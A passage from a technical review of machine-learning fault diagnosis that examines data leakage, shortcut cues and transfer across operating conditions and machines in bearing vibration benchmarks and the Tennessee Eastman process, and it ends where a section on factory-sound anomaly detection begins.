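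A correct frequency also doesn't prove that the network measured the knocks. At a constant speed, each type of fault has one frequency, so a network that recognised the bearing could learn to output the matching number. Each segment contained 1,024 measurements, which cover 16 milliseconds at the full Paderborn sampling rate. That is only slightly longer than the 13 milliseconds between two outer-ring knocks.

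### A score that others could not reproduce

The low scores on unseen bearings conflict with a result from Lessmeier and colleagues, who made the collection. They used five healthy bearings, five with natural inner-ring damage and five with natural outer-ring damage. In each of ten rounds, they trained on three bearings from each class and tested on the other two. A decision tree, a random forest and a majority vote of seven methods were each 98.3% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce this, though they note that two later studies also report strong results and appear to have kept training and test bearings separate.

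The two tests use different metrics (accuracy and AUROC), different features and some different bearings. Lessmeier and colleagues also seem to have used only one setting. They had 400 test results per class, which matches ten rounds with two bearings and 20 recordings of each, whereas four settings would have given 1,600. A single setting makes the task easier because the fault frequencies stay the same.

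Their choice of features may have raised the score too. They kept the features that best separated the classes, using the cut-off that gave the best results. They don't say whether they left the test bearings out when making this choice. If they included them, information from the test leaked into the model even though the split itself was sound.

Other methods did much worse in the same test. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, were 83.3% accurate, a nearest-neighbour method 62.5% and a neural network 44.2%. Lessmeier and colleagues suggest overfitting as a reason, and they hadn't tuned the neural network. Since a single decision tree did as well as a forest, a few features may have been enough to separate these 15 bearings. A tree can ignore the other features, whereas a nearest-neighbour method compares all of them at once. Testing the same features on new bearings would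 show whether they work more widely. When Lessmeier and colleagues added three bearings with damage to both rings, the accuracy of the best methods fell to 91.3%.

### Ignoring the operating condition or adapting to it

Engineers can prevent the loss of recall at a new speed by training a model on features that stay the same in every operating condition, or by adapting the model to the condition, as the simple rule does when it recalculates the fault frequency. In *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a gearbox with damaged teeth to examine when training on unchanging features is enough.

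They trained a network called an encoder to turn each piece of vibration into 64 numbers that would be useful in two operating conditions. At each step, training improves the network on one condition and checks whether the improvement also helps on the other. If L₁ and L₂ are the losses in the two conditions, the method minimises

L₁(θ) + γ L₂(θ − α∇L₁(θ))

The expression θ − α∇L₁(θ) gives the network's parameters after a step of size α that lowers the first loss, and γ sets the weight of the check. A feature that works in only one condition gives a high loss in the second term.

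Han and colleagues then compared two classifiers that used the encoder's output. They trained the first together with the encoder. They trained the second afterwards, without changing the encoder, and made it so simple that only its final layer could learn. Both were 100% accurate when the load changed between 20 and 15 newton-metres. When the speed changed between 2,000 and 1,500 revolutions a minute, the first averaged 80% accuracy on a broken tooth and the second averaged 95%.

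They conclude that shared features are enough when the condition has little effect on the signal, as with load. A change of speed affects the signal more and can be confused with signs of the fault, so they recommend retraining the classifier in such cases. The contrast between speed and load is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that retraining adapts a model to a new speed. Both steady speeds were in the training data, and only the transitions between them were new. The second classifier was trained on the same two conditions as the first and received no speed measurement, so it may have done better only because it was simpler. The encoder's output still formed separate groups for each condition as well as for each fault, so the encoder hadn't discarded the operating condition.

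The physics of bearings suggests treating speed and load differently. An outer-ring pit on a 6203 causes about 3.05 knocks per turn of the shaft at any speed, so the fault's peak in the envelope spectrum stays in place once an engineer rescales the spectrum by the shaft speed. A change of load barely moves the peak but can change its height, so a model still needs examples at several loads. Even with both steps, the model needs examples from more bearings, because it can still learn the peak heights of one particular bearing from the rescaled spectrum.

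## Moving a bearing classifier to a rebuilt or different machine

The Case Western Reserve and Paderborn tests evaluated each classifier on the same rig that supplied its training data. A plant that buys a classifier will use it on its own machines, which have different resonances, sensors and bearings. Even on the original rig, changing a bearing requires opening the housing, which can also change the vibration.

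### Which cues survive

The spectrum at the sensor is the spectrum of the knocks multiplied by the transfer function of the structure, so it helps to ask which of the two a change affects:

| Change | What it alters | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the same bearing | Alignment and tightness, and so the resonances | The damage and the rate of the knocks |
| Moving the sensor | The path from the bearing, and how loud other parts seem | The rate of the knocks |
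| Using another machine | The resonances, the background noise and often the bearing size | The knocks per turn, if the bearing has the same geometry |
| Using another sampling rate | The number of measurements per knock and the highest frequency in the recording | The vibration itself |

The knock rate is the most durable cue, but its meaning depends on the bearing. About 5.4 knocks per turn indicate an inner-race pit in a 6205. In a bearing with 13 balls and a d/D of 0.17, the same rate would indicate an outer-race pit. A classifier for many machines therefore needs the bearing's dimensions as well as the shaft speed.

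Refitting can also create a false cue. Matania and colleagues note that taking a rig apart to change the bearing often alters the vibration in ways unrelated to the fault. Suppose a technician tightens the housing bolts slightly more when fitting the bearing with an inner-race pit. Every recording of that pit, at every load, then has slightly higher resonant frequencies, and a model can learn to treat the effect of the tighter bolts as a sign of the pit. Splitting the data by recording or by load won't reveal this, because the bolts are equally tight in every recording of the pit.

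### A healthy bearing that looked damaged

Ooijevaar, Pichler and colleagues gave an early warning about this problem in *A Comparison of Vibration based Bearing Fault Diagnostic Methods* (2019). They fitted five bearings of the same type into a gearbox in turn, two healthy and three with inner-race damage, and compared three diagnostic methods.

One method selected a few features from a list of 83 general ones. Its classifier was trained on one healthy bearing and two damaged ones, then tested on new recordings of those three and of two unseen bearings, one healthy and one damaged. With the motor at 3,000 revolutions a minute, it classified all 199 segments from the unseen healthy bearing correctly. At 1,500 revolutions a minute it classified none of them correctly, and at 600 only two. The team had reported problems fitting this bearing into its housing. The classifier made no errors on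 the unseen damaged bearing at any speed, so a test without the unseen healthy bearing would have made it look reliable.

Another method was trained on all five bearings to identify which one each sample came from. It was 91 to 96% accurate, and it distinguished the two healthy bearings in 43 of 46 test samples. Neither had a fault, so the method must have used differences in the bearings themselves, in how they sat in the housing, or in some other aspect of the measuring sessions. Ooijevaar and colleagues concluded that training and testing on the same bearing in the same assembly can give a misleading accuracy, and that training data should include refitted bearings.

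One badly fitted bearing doesn't show how much ordinary refitting matters. To measure that, someone would have to remove and refit the same healthy bearing several times, which would also separate the effect of the assembly from that of the bearing.

### The McMaster study and its hidden shift

Wheat and colleagues, at McMaster University, found that even very simple methods score higher with a lenient split. They combined two inputs, the ordinary and the envelope spectrum, with three ways of reducing a spectrum to a few numbers. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most and ignores the labels. Linear discriminant analysis finds the directions that best separate the labelled classes. Supervised principal component analysis is a version of the first method that also uses the labels. They tested the six combinations on data from McMaster and Paderborn, using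 three ways of splitting the data. Accuracy dropped by more than 40% depending on the split.

Researchers already expected the data to shift when the bearing model, operating condition or sensor position changed. The McMaster results showed a shift that none of these changes explains. A follow-up paper, *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions* (Wheat, Habibi and colleagues, 2025), describes the danger as overfitting to specific bearings and treats each bearing as a separate source of data, even when the bearings are the same model. Changing a bearing also means reassembling the machine, so the shift may come partly from how the bearing was fitted.

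The McMaster team doesn't expect its excellent results with ordinary spectra to carry over to other bearings. It judged ten of the 55 earlier Paderborn papers likely to be affected, so although few papers were rigorous, the others didn't necessarily all have inflated scores.

The follow-up also tried a remedy, on a motor with three healthy and three damaged bearings. Each test used a bearing, a speed and a load that were all absent from the training data. The method chooses the number of measurements in a segment, N, from the sampling rate f_s and the shaft speed f_shaft:

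N = 4 f_s / f_shaft

Each segment covers four turns of the shaft, so every multiple of the shaft speed stays at the same place in the spectrum. At 48,000 measurements a second, the number of measurements in a segment, N, is 5,760 at 2,000 revolutions a minute and 2,880 at 4,000. A regression fitted to healthy recordings then removes the expected effect of speed and load on the energy.

With this method applied to the envelope, a simple classifier was 94% accurate at telling healthy bearings from damaged ones, compared with 58% for ordinary spectra and 34% for ordinary envelope spectra. It was right for 17 of 18 combinations of bearing and speed, and its one error was to call a healthy bearing damaged. Accuracy was 89% with only the sensor on the motor's casing and 63% with only the one under the test bench. The result is encouraging for new bearings, but the motor was the same throughout,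 and the new speeds and loads were within the range of the training data.

### Sampling rate as a false cue

A difference in sampling rate can reveal the label even on a single rig. Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, report that the healthy Case Western Reserve recordings have 48,000 measurements a second, while the fault recordings they used have 12,000. A segment of 1,024 measurements therefore lasts 21 milliseconds for a healthy bearing and 85 milliseconds for a damaged one. A model can tell the two apart using any feature that depends on the time scale, such as how much the signal changes from one measurement to the next.

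They also found that an earlier version of their work had treated one inner-race pit, recorded at both sampling rates, as two different faults. They removed the duplicate and reduced the healthy recordings to 12,000 measurements a second before cutting segments. These corrections are easy to make, but several earlier rounds of corrections had missed the duplicate.

After the correction, three features based on the fault frequencies gave an accuracy of 99.57% on these data. The success didn't extend to a rig at Jiangnan University, where a segment of 1,024 measurements covers only a fifth to a third of a turn. The short segments may be one reason, because the rhythm of the knocks is hard to measure when a segment contains only one or two.

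### The leakage-safe benchmark

In the benchmark that Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik presented at the 2026 European conference of the PHM (prognostics and health management) Society, every recording stays on one side of the split, and each of the six scenarios changes one thing between training and testing. They tried four classical models, including logistic regression and a random forest, on general features of the signal. They also tried four neural networks: a fully connected one, and convolutional ones using raw signals, spectra and spectrograms. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes. The table gives the best classical model and the selected network for each scenario, with the network's score averaged over three training runs:

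| Data | Training | Test | Same bearings in both? | Classical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | Three loads | Fourth load | Yes | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Case Western | 12,000 measurements a second | 48,000 measurements a second | Yes | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| Case Western | 7 and 14-mil pits | 21-mil pits | No | 0.401 | 0.512 |
| Paderborn | 1,500 rpm | 900 rpm | Yes | 0.491 | 0.537 |
| Paderborn | Artificial damage | Real damage | No | 0.634 | 0.637 |
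| Paderborn | All but four bearings | Those four bearings | No | 0.355 | 0.326 |

Random guessing would score about 0.33 in the second, third and fifth scenarios, which have three equally common classes, and about 0.25 with four such classes.

The rules separate the recordings and keep the test data out of the tuning of the classical models, but three of the six scenarios still test on bearings that also appear in the training data. Matania and colleagues had already shown that this matters for the Paderborn data. Their simple classifiers scored well when no recording was split between the training and test sets, and did badly only when all recordings of a fault were in the same set.

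The perfect score in the first scenario is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised faults. The sampling rate may also have helped it tell healthy segments from faulty ones. The benchmark doesn't resample its recordings, so if Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues are right about the sampling rate of the healthy recordings, a healthy segment lasts 43 milliseconds and a faulty one lasts 171 milliseconds.

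Low scores also need careful interpretation. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik count the change of sampling rate among the hardest transfers, even though it introduces no new bearings. Ringing at 3,000 Hz completes a cycle in 4 measurements at the lower rate and 16 at the higher one, so the same vibration appears four times slower in the network's input. Resampling the signals to a common rate might remove much of the difficulty.

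Changing the speed is a harder problem. Networks trained on every Paderborn bearing, but only at 1,500 revolutions a minute, scored about 0.54 at 900. This suggests that performance drops a great deal at a new speed even when the bearings are familiar, a question the previous section left open.

The last scenario is closest to ordinary use, and neither kind of model did much better than guessing on it. But its test set has only one bearing for each of the four classes, so choosing different bearings could change the score considerably.

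### From one rig to another

*A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) tests one large model on ten public bearing collections. Besides vibration, the model receives the speed, the load, the bearing's dimensions and its fault frequencies. Its accuracy was 99.4% when the researchers mixed all the segments and split them at random. When they left out one operating condition at a time, accuracy was above 80% in 17 of 26 cases, but only 65% for the Paderborn data at 900 revolutions a minute. Eight published methods scored 26 to 39% at that speed.

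Accuracy was much lower when a whole rig was left out of training. It ranged from 20 to 63% on the unseen rig and averaged 40%, while guessing among the five possible answers would give 20%. The paper attributes this to the number of things that change at once between rigs, including the bearing, the sensor and its position, the vibration path and the background noise. The rig with 63% accuracy had a common type of bearing and a shaft speed that also occurred in another collection, which may explain the better result.

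When the model only had to distinguish healthy bearings from faulty ones, its accuracy was 63 to 91%, averaging 73%. The paper takes this as a sign that the model had learned what healthy machines have in common. But about 71% of the segments in the paper's random test set were faulty, so always predicting "faulty" would have scored about 71% there. The rig where accuracy reached 91% has three fault types, each at three severities, and one healthy state. If all ten states were equally common, always predicting "faulty" would score 90%.

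With five labelled examples from the new rig per fault in each of up to three operating conditions, accuracy rose to between 57 and 100%, and on one rig from 20 to 96%. The researchers chose the examples by fault and operating condition and tested on the rest of the collection, so the same bearings could appear in both the examples and the test data. The model may have learned to recognise the new rig's bearings, in which case the gain would shrink when the plant replaced them.

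Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng (2026) report one successful transfer in *FreqCondNorm*. Their network adjusts its internal scaling to the sampling rate and first trains without labels on four of five collections. It then assigns each recording from the fifth to the class with the most similar average. It was 82.1% accurate on bearings from the Society for Machinery Failure Prevention Technology, but 24.7% on the Case Western Reserve bearings and 9.9% on a gearbox. When its training included Case Western Reserve data and the data were split by recording, it reached 99.2% on those bearings.

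Raounak and colleagues conclude that transfer works between bearings but not from bearings to gearboxes. The 24.7% result counts against the claim that it works between bearings. The good result also needs checking, because they list one sampling rate for that collection, while the study of ten collections lists two, one twice the other. If their software treated all the recordings as having the higher rate, those made at the lower rate would appear at twice their true speed. The classifier could then use this difference to identify the label if the sampling rate differed between classes.

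Neither study tested its model on machines in a working plant, so the scores show how hard it is to move a classifier between test collections but don't measure how often it would fail in the field.

### What each test says about a new plant

From weakest to strongest, a high score supports these conclusions:

1. **New segments of the training recordings.** The model can recognise those recordings. This says almost nothing about another plant.
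2. **New recordings or loads with the same bearings.** The model may work on this machine until someone refits or replaces a bearing.
3. **The same bearings after refitting.** The model doesn't depend on one particular assembly, though it may still recognise the individual bearings.
4. **New bearings on the same rig.** The model may keep working on this machine after a repair. Other cues can remain: *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) notes that in the Ottawa collection the manufacturer of a bearing correlates with its fault, which a bearing-wise split doesn't change.
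5. **A different rig, with no examples from it in training.** The model can cope with at least one change of machine. Success on several varied rigs is much better evidence, given how widely the ten scores above differ.
6. **Machines in the new plant.** This measures what the user wants to know, provided that the machines in the test are typical and absent from training.

A plant can begin the last test before anything breaks by running the classifier on a fair number of healthy machines and counting false alarms. Ten may be too few. If each has a 26% chance of causing a false alarm, all ten will still pass about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Measuring how many faults the classifier misses requires damaged machines. A plant without any could fit damaged bearings to a spare machine, and refit healthy bearings to it for comparison.

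## The Tennessee Eastman plant: when the operating mode stands in for the fault

A classifier can use the operating mode as a shortcut if the data contain a given fault in only some modes. This can happen even in a simulated plant, which has no worn housing or loose bolt for a model to recognise. Researchers often study this problem on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation in which they can run any fault in any mode.

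### The plant and its six modes

James Downs and Ernest Vogel published the process in 1993 as a realistic test for control and monitoring systems. The plant makes two liquids, G and H, from the gases A, C, D and E. The feed also contains an inert gas, B, and the reactions produce an unwanted by-product, F:

- A + C + D → G
- A + C + E → H
- A + E → F
- 3D → 2F

All four reactions release heat, so the reactor needs constant cooling. The reactor's output goes through a condenser and then a separator, which splits liquid from vapour. A compressor sends gas back to the reactor, and a stripper cleans the liquid product.

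The six modes combine three product mixes with two production rates. Modes 1, 2 and 3 make G and H in mass ratios of 50/50, 10/90 and 90/10 at a fixed rate. Modes 4, 5 and 6 make the same three mixes at the plant's maximum rate.

*Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (Montesuma, Mulas and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the plant with 53 variables, of which 41 are measurements and 12 are settings that the controllers adjust, such as valve positions. This version has 28 faults, 20 from the original process and eight that other researchers added later. Some are sudden steps, such as the loss of feed A. Others are random fluctuations or sticking valves, and a few have no stated cause.

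### How feedback control moves a fault

Fault 4 is a sudden change in the temperature of the water that cools the reactor. If the water becomes warmer, it removes less heat, and the reactor starts to warm up. A controller then opens the cooling valve further until the reactor temperature returns to its set point. The lasting sign of the fault is a valve that is more open than usual, so a model that received only the reactor temperature would have just a brief disturbance to detect.

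Readings taken soon after a fault can therefore conflict with its final effect, as Li, Atoui and Li (2025) point out in *Attention-Based Multiscale Temporal Fusion Network for Uncertain-Mode Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes*. Their network learns to give some moments in a recording more weight than others.

The valve's normal position also depends on the mode. Suppose it is 40% open in mode 1 and 55% open in mode 4, and warm water opens it by another ten points. A reading of 50% then indicates a fault in mode 1, but in mode 4 it is below the healthy level. If the valve is already almost fully open at the highest production rate, the controller can't compensate and the reactor stays hot, so the lasting effect of the same fault is on reactor temperature instead of valve position. D is an ingredient of G, and mode 3 makes about seven times as much G as mode 2, so a disturbance in the D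 feed should have more effect in mode 3.

Montesuma and colleagues found such differences when they compared how pairs of sensors vary together in modes 1 and 2. For three of the faults, all involving the separator or the condenser, the pattern of correlations changed drastically. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) plots a trained network's internal features for fault 2, a change in the amount of inert gas in the feed. The recordings formed two separate clusters, one for mode 1 and one for mode 4, even though they all had the same label.

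### A model that reads only the mode

Suppose a plant has 200 recordings, 100 from each of two modes. Warm cooling water occurred only in mode 1, and the loss of feed A only in mode 2. Four recordings from each mode are healthy. A working plant would have a larger share of healthy recordings, but simulated benchmarks often consist almost entirely of faults.

A "mode-only" model reports warm water for everything in mode 1 and lost feed for everything in mode 2. A "detect, then guess" model can really tell that something is wrong, but it uses the mode to decide which fault to report. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The cells for each mode give the numbers of healthy, warm-water and lost-feed recordings, in that order:

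| Recordings | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode-only accuracy | Detect-then-guess accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairing | 4, 96, 0 | 4, 0, 96 | 96% | 100% |
| Both faults in both modes | 4, 48, 48 | 4, 48, 48 | 48% | 52% |
| Pairing reversed | 4, 0, 96 | 4, 96, 0 | 0% | 4% |

A random split of the original recordings keeps each fault paired with its operating mode, so both models would pass an ordinary test. Extra healthy recordings would expose the mode-only model, because it raises an alarm on every one. The detect-then-guess model classifies healthy recordings correctly in both modes, so its error shows only when a fault occurs in a different mode from the one it was paired with.

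### Faults recorded in only some modes

Plants can hardly ever collect data on every fault in every operating mode, because causing faults on purpose is expensive and dangerous, according to *Fault Diagnosis across Heterogeneous Domains via Self-Adaptive Temporal-Spatial Attention and Sample Generation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025).

The four tasks come from the Tennessee Eastman process, and each has two operating modes and 15 faults. In the training data, seven faults appeared only in one mode and the remaining eight only in the second, while healthy recordings came from both. The test data had all 15 faults in both modes. Two ordinary networks averaged about 36% accuracy over the four tasks.

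The scores for individual faults suggest that some models recognized certain faults only in the mode where training had included them. In the task with modes 2 and 5, a recall of exactly 9.09%, or one in eleven, occurs eight times among the five models that Li and colleagues used for comparison. The published scores are consistent with a test set that has, for nearly every fault, 140 segments from the mode in which training included it and 1,400 from the other mode. A model that caught the fault every time in the familiar mode and never in the unfamiliar one would have a recall of 140/1,540, or 9.09%.

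The make-up of the test set also explains the low averages. With these proportions, a model that correctly classified every familiar combination of fault and mode but misclassified every new combination involving a fault would be about 10% accurate overall. In the hardest task, with modes 1 and 4, the two ordinary networks scored 14.6% and 15.8%.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to generate the missing recordings. They assume that a fault moves each sensor by the same number of standard deviations in every mode. If μ and σ are a sensor's mean and standard deviation in healthy operation, a reading x from mode A becomes this reading in mode B:

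x_B = μ_B + σ_B (x − μ_A)/σ_A

In the cooling valve example, the healthy average in mode 1 is 40%, with a standard deviation of 2. A faulty reading of 50% is therefore five standard deviations above normal. If the healthy average in mode 4 is 55% and the standard deviation is 3, the generated reading is 55 + 5 × 3, or 70%. Li and colleagues also blend healthy and faulty recordings to imitate faults that are still developing.

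They then gave the same generated recordings to the other models. These are the average accuracies over the four tasks:

| Model | Without recordings mapped between modes | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 35.8% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network with two-way recurrent layers | 35.7% | 91.3% |
| Blended samples and metric learning | 43.0% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial and metric learning | 46.2% | 90.4% |
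| Adversarial and contrastive learning | 68.6% | 88.9% |
| Li and colleagues' network | 57.6% | 96.9% |

The two ordinary networks gained the most and outperformed the three methods that other researchers had designed for changes of mode. The ordinary networks did well once the training data contained every fault in both modes, even though half of the combinations were artificial, so their design was evidently not the main problem.

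The mapping is crude, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a mapping based only on healthy data may place the faults wrongly. For example, it can't represent a valve that reaches its limit, because it could produce a reading above 100%. They also chose 15 of the 28 faults, and the assumption may hold less well for the other 13.

A test on physical equipment gave a similar result. On a heating and cooling rig at Wuhan University of Technology, the training data included a pump blockage only in one mode and a pipe blockage only in the other. Their network was 99.93% accurate on all combinations of fault and mode, making a single error. They report no other model on this rig, so it isn't clear whether the missing combinations made the task difficult.

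### Every fault in every mode

The benchmark by Montesuma and colleagues pairs faults and modes differently. It has 17,289 samples, each covering 30 hours of readings from 34 sensors. Each of the six modes has about 100 samples of every fault and about 100 healthy ones, so the mode is almost useless for predicting the fault. A model that used only the mode would be right about 3% of the time, the same as guessing at random among the 29 possible answers.

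They also standardised each sensor within each mode, subtracting its average in that mode and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the mode's typical levels before training starts. Standardising also requires data from the new mode, so even a model "without adaptation" gets some benefit from that data. The averages include both healthy and faulty samples, and a plant that had just started a new mode wouldn't have the faulty ones.

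The most recent figures are from September 2026, when Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, trained models on five modes and tested them on the sixth. The table compares a network without further adaptation with Montesuma's own method, which uses optimal transport:

| Mode left out of labelled training | No adaptation | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
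| 1 | 82.4% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 67.0% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 89.8% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| 6 | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| Average | 79.2% | 87.3% |

The change of mode may not account for all of the 20.8 points missing from the 79.2% average, because a model trained and tested in the same mode may also make mistakes. Montesuma and colleagues trained such models for the original benchmark and plotted their accuracy as an upper limit for adaptation, but Montesuma's 2026 table has no matching within-mode figures. Adaptation gained eight points, which suggests that the change of mode lowers accuracy by at least that much, and possibly more. Without within-mode scores, it is also hard to tell whether mode 2 is difficult only for models trained in other modes or also for models trained in mode 2 itself.

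There is some evidence that mode 2 is hard to transfer models to. Montesuma and colleagues measured the statistical distances between the modes and found that mode 2 is far from the others. Modes 3 and 6 are the closest pair, and modes 1, 4 and 5 form another group. The product mix alone doesn't explain this, since modes 2 and 5 make the same mix. In their tests, models transferred well within the two groups but badly to mode 2.

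Modes 1 and 4 are similar by this measure, yet Li and colleagues' hardest task involved these two modes. The standardisation may explain part of the contrast, since it removes differences in level between modes. The pairing of faults with modes probably matters too, because a model trained on examples of a fault from only one mode can learn to treat any remaining difference between the modes, however small, as a sign of the fault.

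### What a drop in a new mode proves

As with bearings at a new speed, a drop in accuracy in a new mode shows that the learned pattern doesn't carry over, but not whether it was a false cue or a true sign of the fault that holds only in some modes. The difference affects what an engineer should do, because a model that relies on a true sign is still useful in the modes it knows, while one that relies on the mode itself may be wrong even there when a different fault occurs.

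The two sets of experiments differ in whether the mode can stand in for the fault. In Montesuma and colleagues' benchmark it can't, because every fault is about equally common in every mode. Each run also has its own random disturbances, so a classifier has no equivalent of an individual bearing to memorise. Most of the loss in performance there probably occurs because the true signs of a fault change with the mode.

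Both explanations are possible in Li and colleagues' tasks. Their generated recordings raised the scores, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the recordings both break the link between mode and fault and give the model examples of what each fault might look like in the other mode.

A model that uses the operating mode to identify a fault should confuse that fault with others from the same mode. In the task with modes 2 and 5, the false-positive rates imply that about 43% of one ordinary network's errors were reports of fault 4 or fault 10, which appeared only in mode 2 in the training data. This is consistent with the network using the mode as a cue, although the published rates don't show in which mode the errors occurred. In the task with modes 1 and 4, the best of the comparison models called many recordings of six faults healthy. This is consistent with the model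 failing to recognise a fault's sign when it took a new form.

A simulator allows a more direct test. Suppose the training data had warm cooling water only in mode 1. An engineer could run modes 1 and 4 with and without the fault, using the same random disturbances each time, so that the two runs in a mode differ only because of the fault. There are then three things to check:

1. **Mode 1, with and without the fault.** If the model reports warm water only when the water is warm, it is responding to something the fault produces. If it reports warm water in both runs, it is using the mode.
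2. **Mode 4, with and without the fault.** If the model passed the first check but misses the fault here, the sign it learned has a limited range.
3. **Mode 1, with faults that the training data had only in other modes.** If the model calls most of them warm water, or some other fault from mode 1, it is probably using the mode to choose between faults.

The third check needs several different faults, because the model may label any one of them as warm water by chance. Engineers at a working plant can usually run only the healthy half of the first two checks. That half would miss a model that detects faults correctly but labels them according to the operating mode.

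The timing of the faults could also give a classifier a shortcut. In these Tennessee Eastman simulations, every fault starts after 30 hours. In Montesuma and colleagues' benchmark, each healthy sample covers the first 30 hours of a run and each faulty sample covers the next 30. If the simulated plant were still settling during the first hours, a classifier could recognize healthy samples by the settling. This cue would work in every mode, so testing on a new mode would not expose it.

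Montesuma and colleagues describe the first 30 hours as a steady state, which makes a strong cue of this kind less likely. Their network also averages its features over the whole sample, so it can't easily use the exact time of an event. But neither they nor Li and colleagues varied the starting time, so we can't tell from their results whether it acts as a cue. A researcher could test this by starting faults at random times and taking healthy samples from later in fault-free runs.

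### Removing the mode from the features

If operators know the current mode, they can train one classifier for each mode and switch between them. This stops the mode from acting as a shortcut, but each classifier can diagnose only the faults recorded in its own mode. Most studies therefore train one model to work in several modes. Domain adaptation uses unlabelled recordings from the new mode during training, while domain generalisation uses no recordings from that mode.

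**Adversarial training** tries to hide the mode from the classifier. The first part of the network turns a recording into features, which go to a fault classifier and a mode classifier. The mode classifier learns to identify the mode from the features. The first part learns to make the fault classifier's loss small and the mode classifier's loss large, so it minimises

L_fault − λ L_mode

where λ sets how much hiding the mode matters. If training succeeds, the mode classifier can do no better than guess.

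Training the network to hide the operating mode conflicts with diagnosis when each fault has its own mode. In the illustrative plant with 200 recordings, features that identify every fault also identify the mode of all 192 faulty recordings. Guessing the mode of the eight healthy recordings and getting half right would bring the mode classifier's accuracy to 98%. The network can hide the mode only by making the warm-water and lost-feed faults harder to tell apart.

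The evidence for adversarial training is mixed. The two methods that include it averaged 46% and 69% across Li and colleagues' four tasks, compared with 36% for the ordinary networks. On a simpler simulated reactor with three temperature settings, they scored 82.2% and 81.5%, slightly below the ordinary networks' 82.8% and 83.6%. Both methods also generate extra samples and change the training in other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of hiding the mode.

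Montesuma and colleagues compared 11 adaptation methods and found that those based on optimal transport beat the adversarial one. Methods that left the features alone and adapted the data afterwards also generally did better than methods that retrained the features to be the same in every mode. The researchers suggest that features retrained this way may be less useful for telling faults apart.

**Instance normalisation** removes a mode's typical levels from each recording separately, so it doesn't need to know the mode. For each channel of the network, it subtracts the average μ over the recording and divides by the standard deviation σ:

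(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If a temperature fluctuates in the same way around 120 degrees in one mode and 130 in another, the two recordings become identical.

Subtracting each segment's average can also erase a fault. If the cooling valve moved from 40% to 50% open before the segment began and stayed there, the fault appears only as a difference in level, which the subtraction removes. A fault that starts during the segment still leaves a visible change. Li and colleagues used segments of 64 readings, or 3.2 hours, from runs where the fault lasted up to 70 hours, so most of their faulty segments began long after the fault did.

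Their results are consistent with this concern. With the rest of their network unchanged, adding instance normalisation raised accuracy from 78.3% to 84.5% in the task with modes 1 and 4, but lowered it from 95.3% to 90.5% in the task with modes 3 and 6. The average over all four tasks hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.8%.

A version that calculates a new scale from the average it has removed and a new shift from the standard deviation reached 96.9%. The network can then restore some of the lost information when it helps. It could also restore the operating mode, which would be risky if the training data still paired each fault with one mode. In this experiment, the training data no longer had that pairing because of the generated recordings.

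Li and colleagues' work on unknown faults instead keeps the differences between modes. Their method divides the recordings of each fault into clusters and stores a centre for each cluster. A recording too far from its cluster's centre counts as an unknown fault. The model can then recognise fault 2 in modes 1 and 4, where it looks different, without treating everything between the two clusters as fault 2.

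**Optimal transport** moves the labelled recordings to where the new mode's recordings lie. The method first looks for the cheapest way to match the two sets. If γ_ij is the share of the data that moves from training recording x_i to new recording x′_j, it minimises

Σ_i Σ_j γ_ij ‖x_i − x′_j‖²

The matching must use every recording on both sides in full. Each training recording then moves to the average position of its matches and keeps its label, and a classifier trains on the moved recordings. Montesuma's 2026 method adds a first step that merges the five training modes into a kind of average data set, called a Wasserstein barycenter, which it then moves to the new mode.

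An example with one sensor shows when this works. Suppose the sensor reads 120 when the plant is healthy and 124 when it is faulty, and in the new mode these readings become 130 and 134. Matching healthy with healthy and faulty with faulty gives a total squared difference of 10² + 10² = 200. The opposite matching gives 14² + 6² = 232, so the method correctly chooses the first, which has the smaller total. Now suppose that the fault lowers the reading in the new mode, from 130 to 126. The correct matching gives 10² + 2² = 104 and the wrong one gives 6² + 6² = 72, so the method swaps the labels.

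Adaptation can lower accuracy, whether for this reason or another. Montesuma and colleagues warn of this when adapting from mode 3 to mode 5. In the 2026 comparison, all 14 earlier variants beat the unadapted network on average, but 11 scored below it when mode 3 was the new mode, three of those by only 0.04 points. Mode 3 was already the easiest mode to transfer to, so there was less room for improvement.

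The benchmark also makes the matching easier than it would be in a real plant, because the unlabelled recordings from the new mode contain every fault in almost the same proportions as the training data. A plant that has just changed modes will have mostly healthy recordings. If half of the training recordings are faulty but only 5% of the new ones are, the method must match at least nine tenths of the faulty training recordings with healthy ones, because it has to use every recording. The classifier will then learn to classify healthy operation as a fault.

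## Factory sounds: normal changes taken for faults

Some plants have no recordings of faults. They can still train a detector on healthy recordings and have it flag any sound that differs from them, but a healthy machine also sounds different when someone speeds it up or moves the microphone. Task 2 of the yearly DCASE challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) compares ways of coping with this. Since 2020, entrants have tried to recognise faulty machines by sound after training only on healthy ones.

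### The task and its scoring

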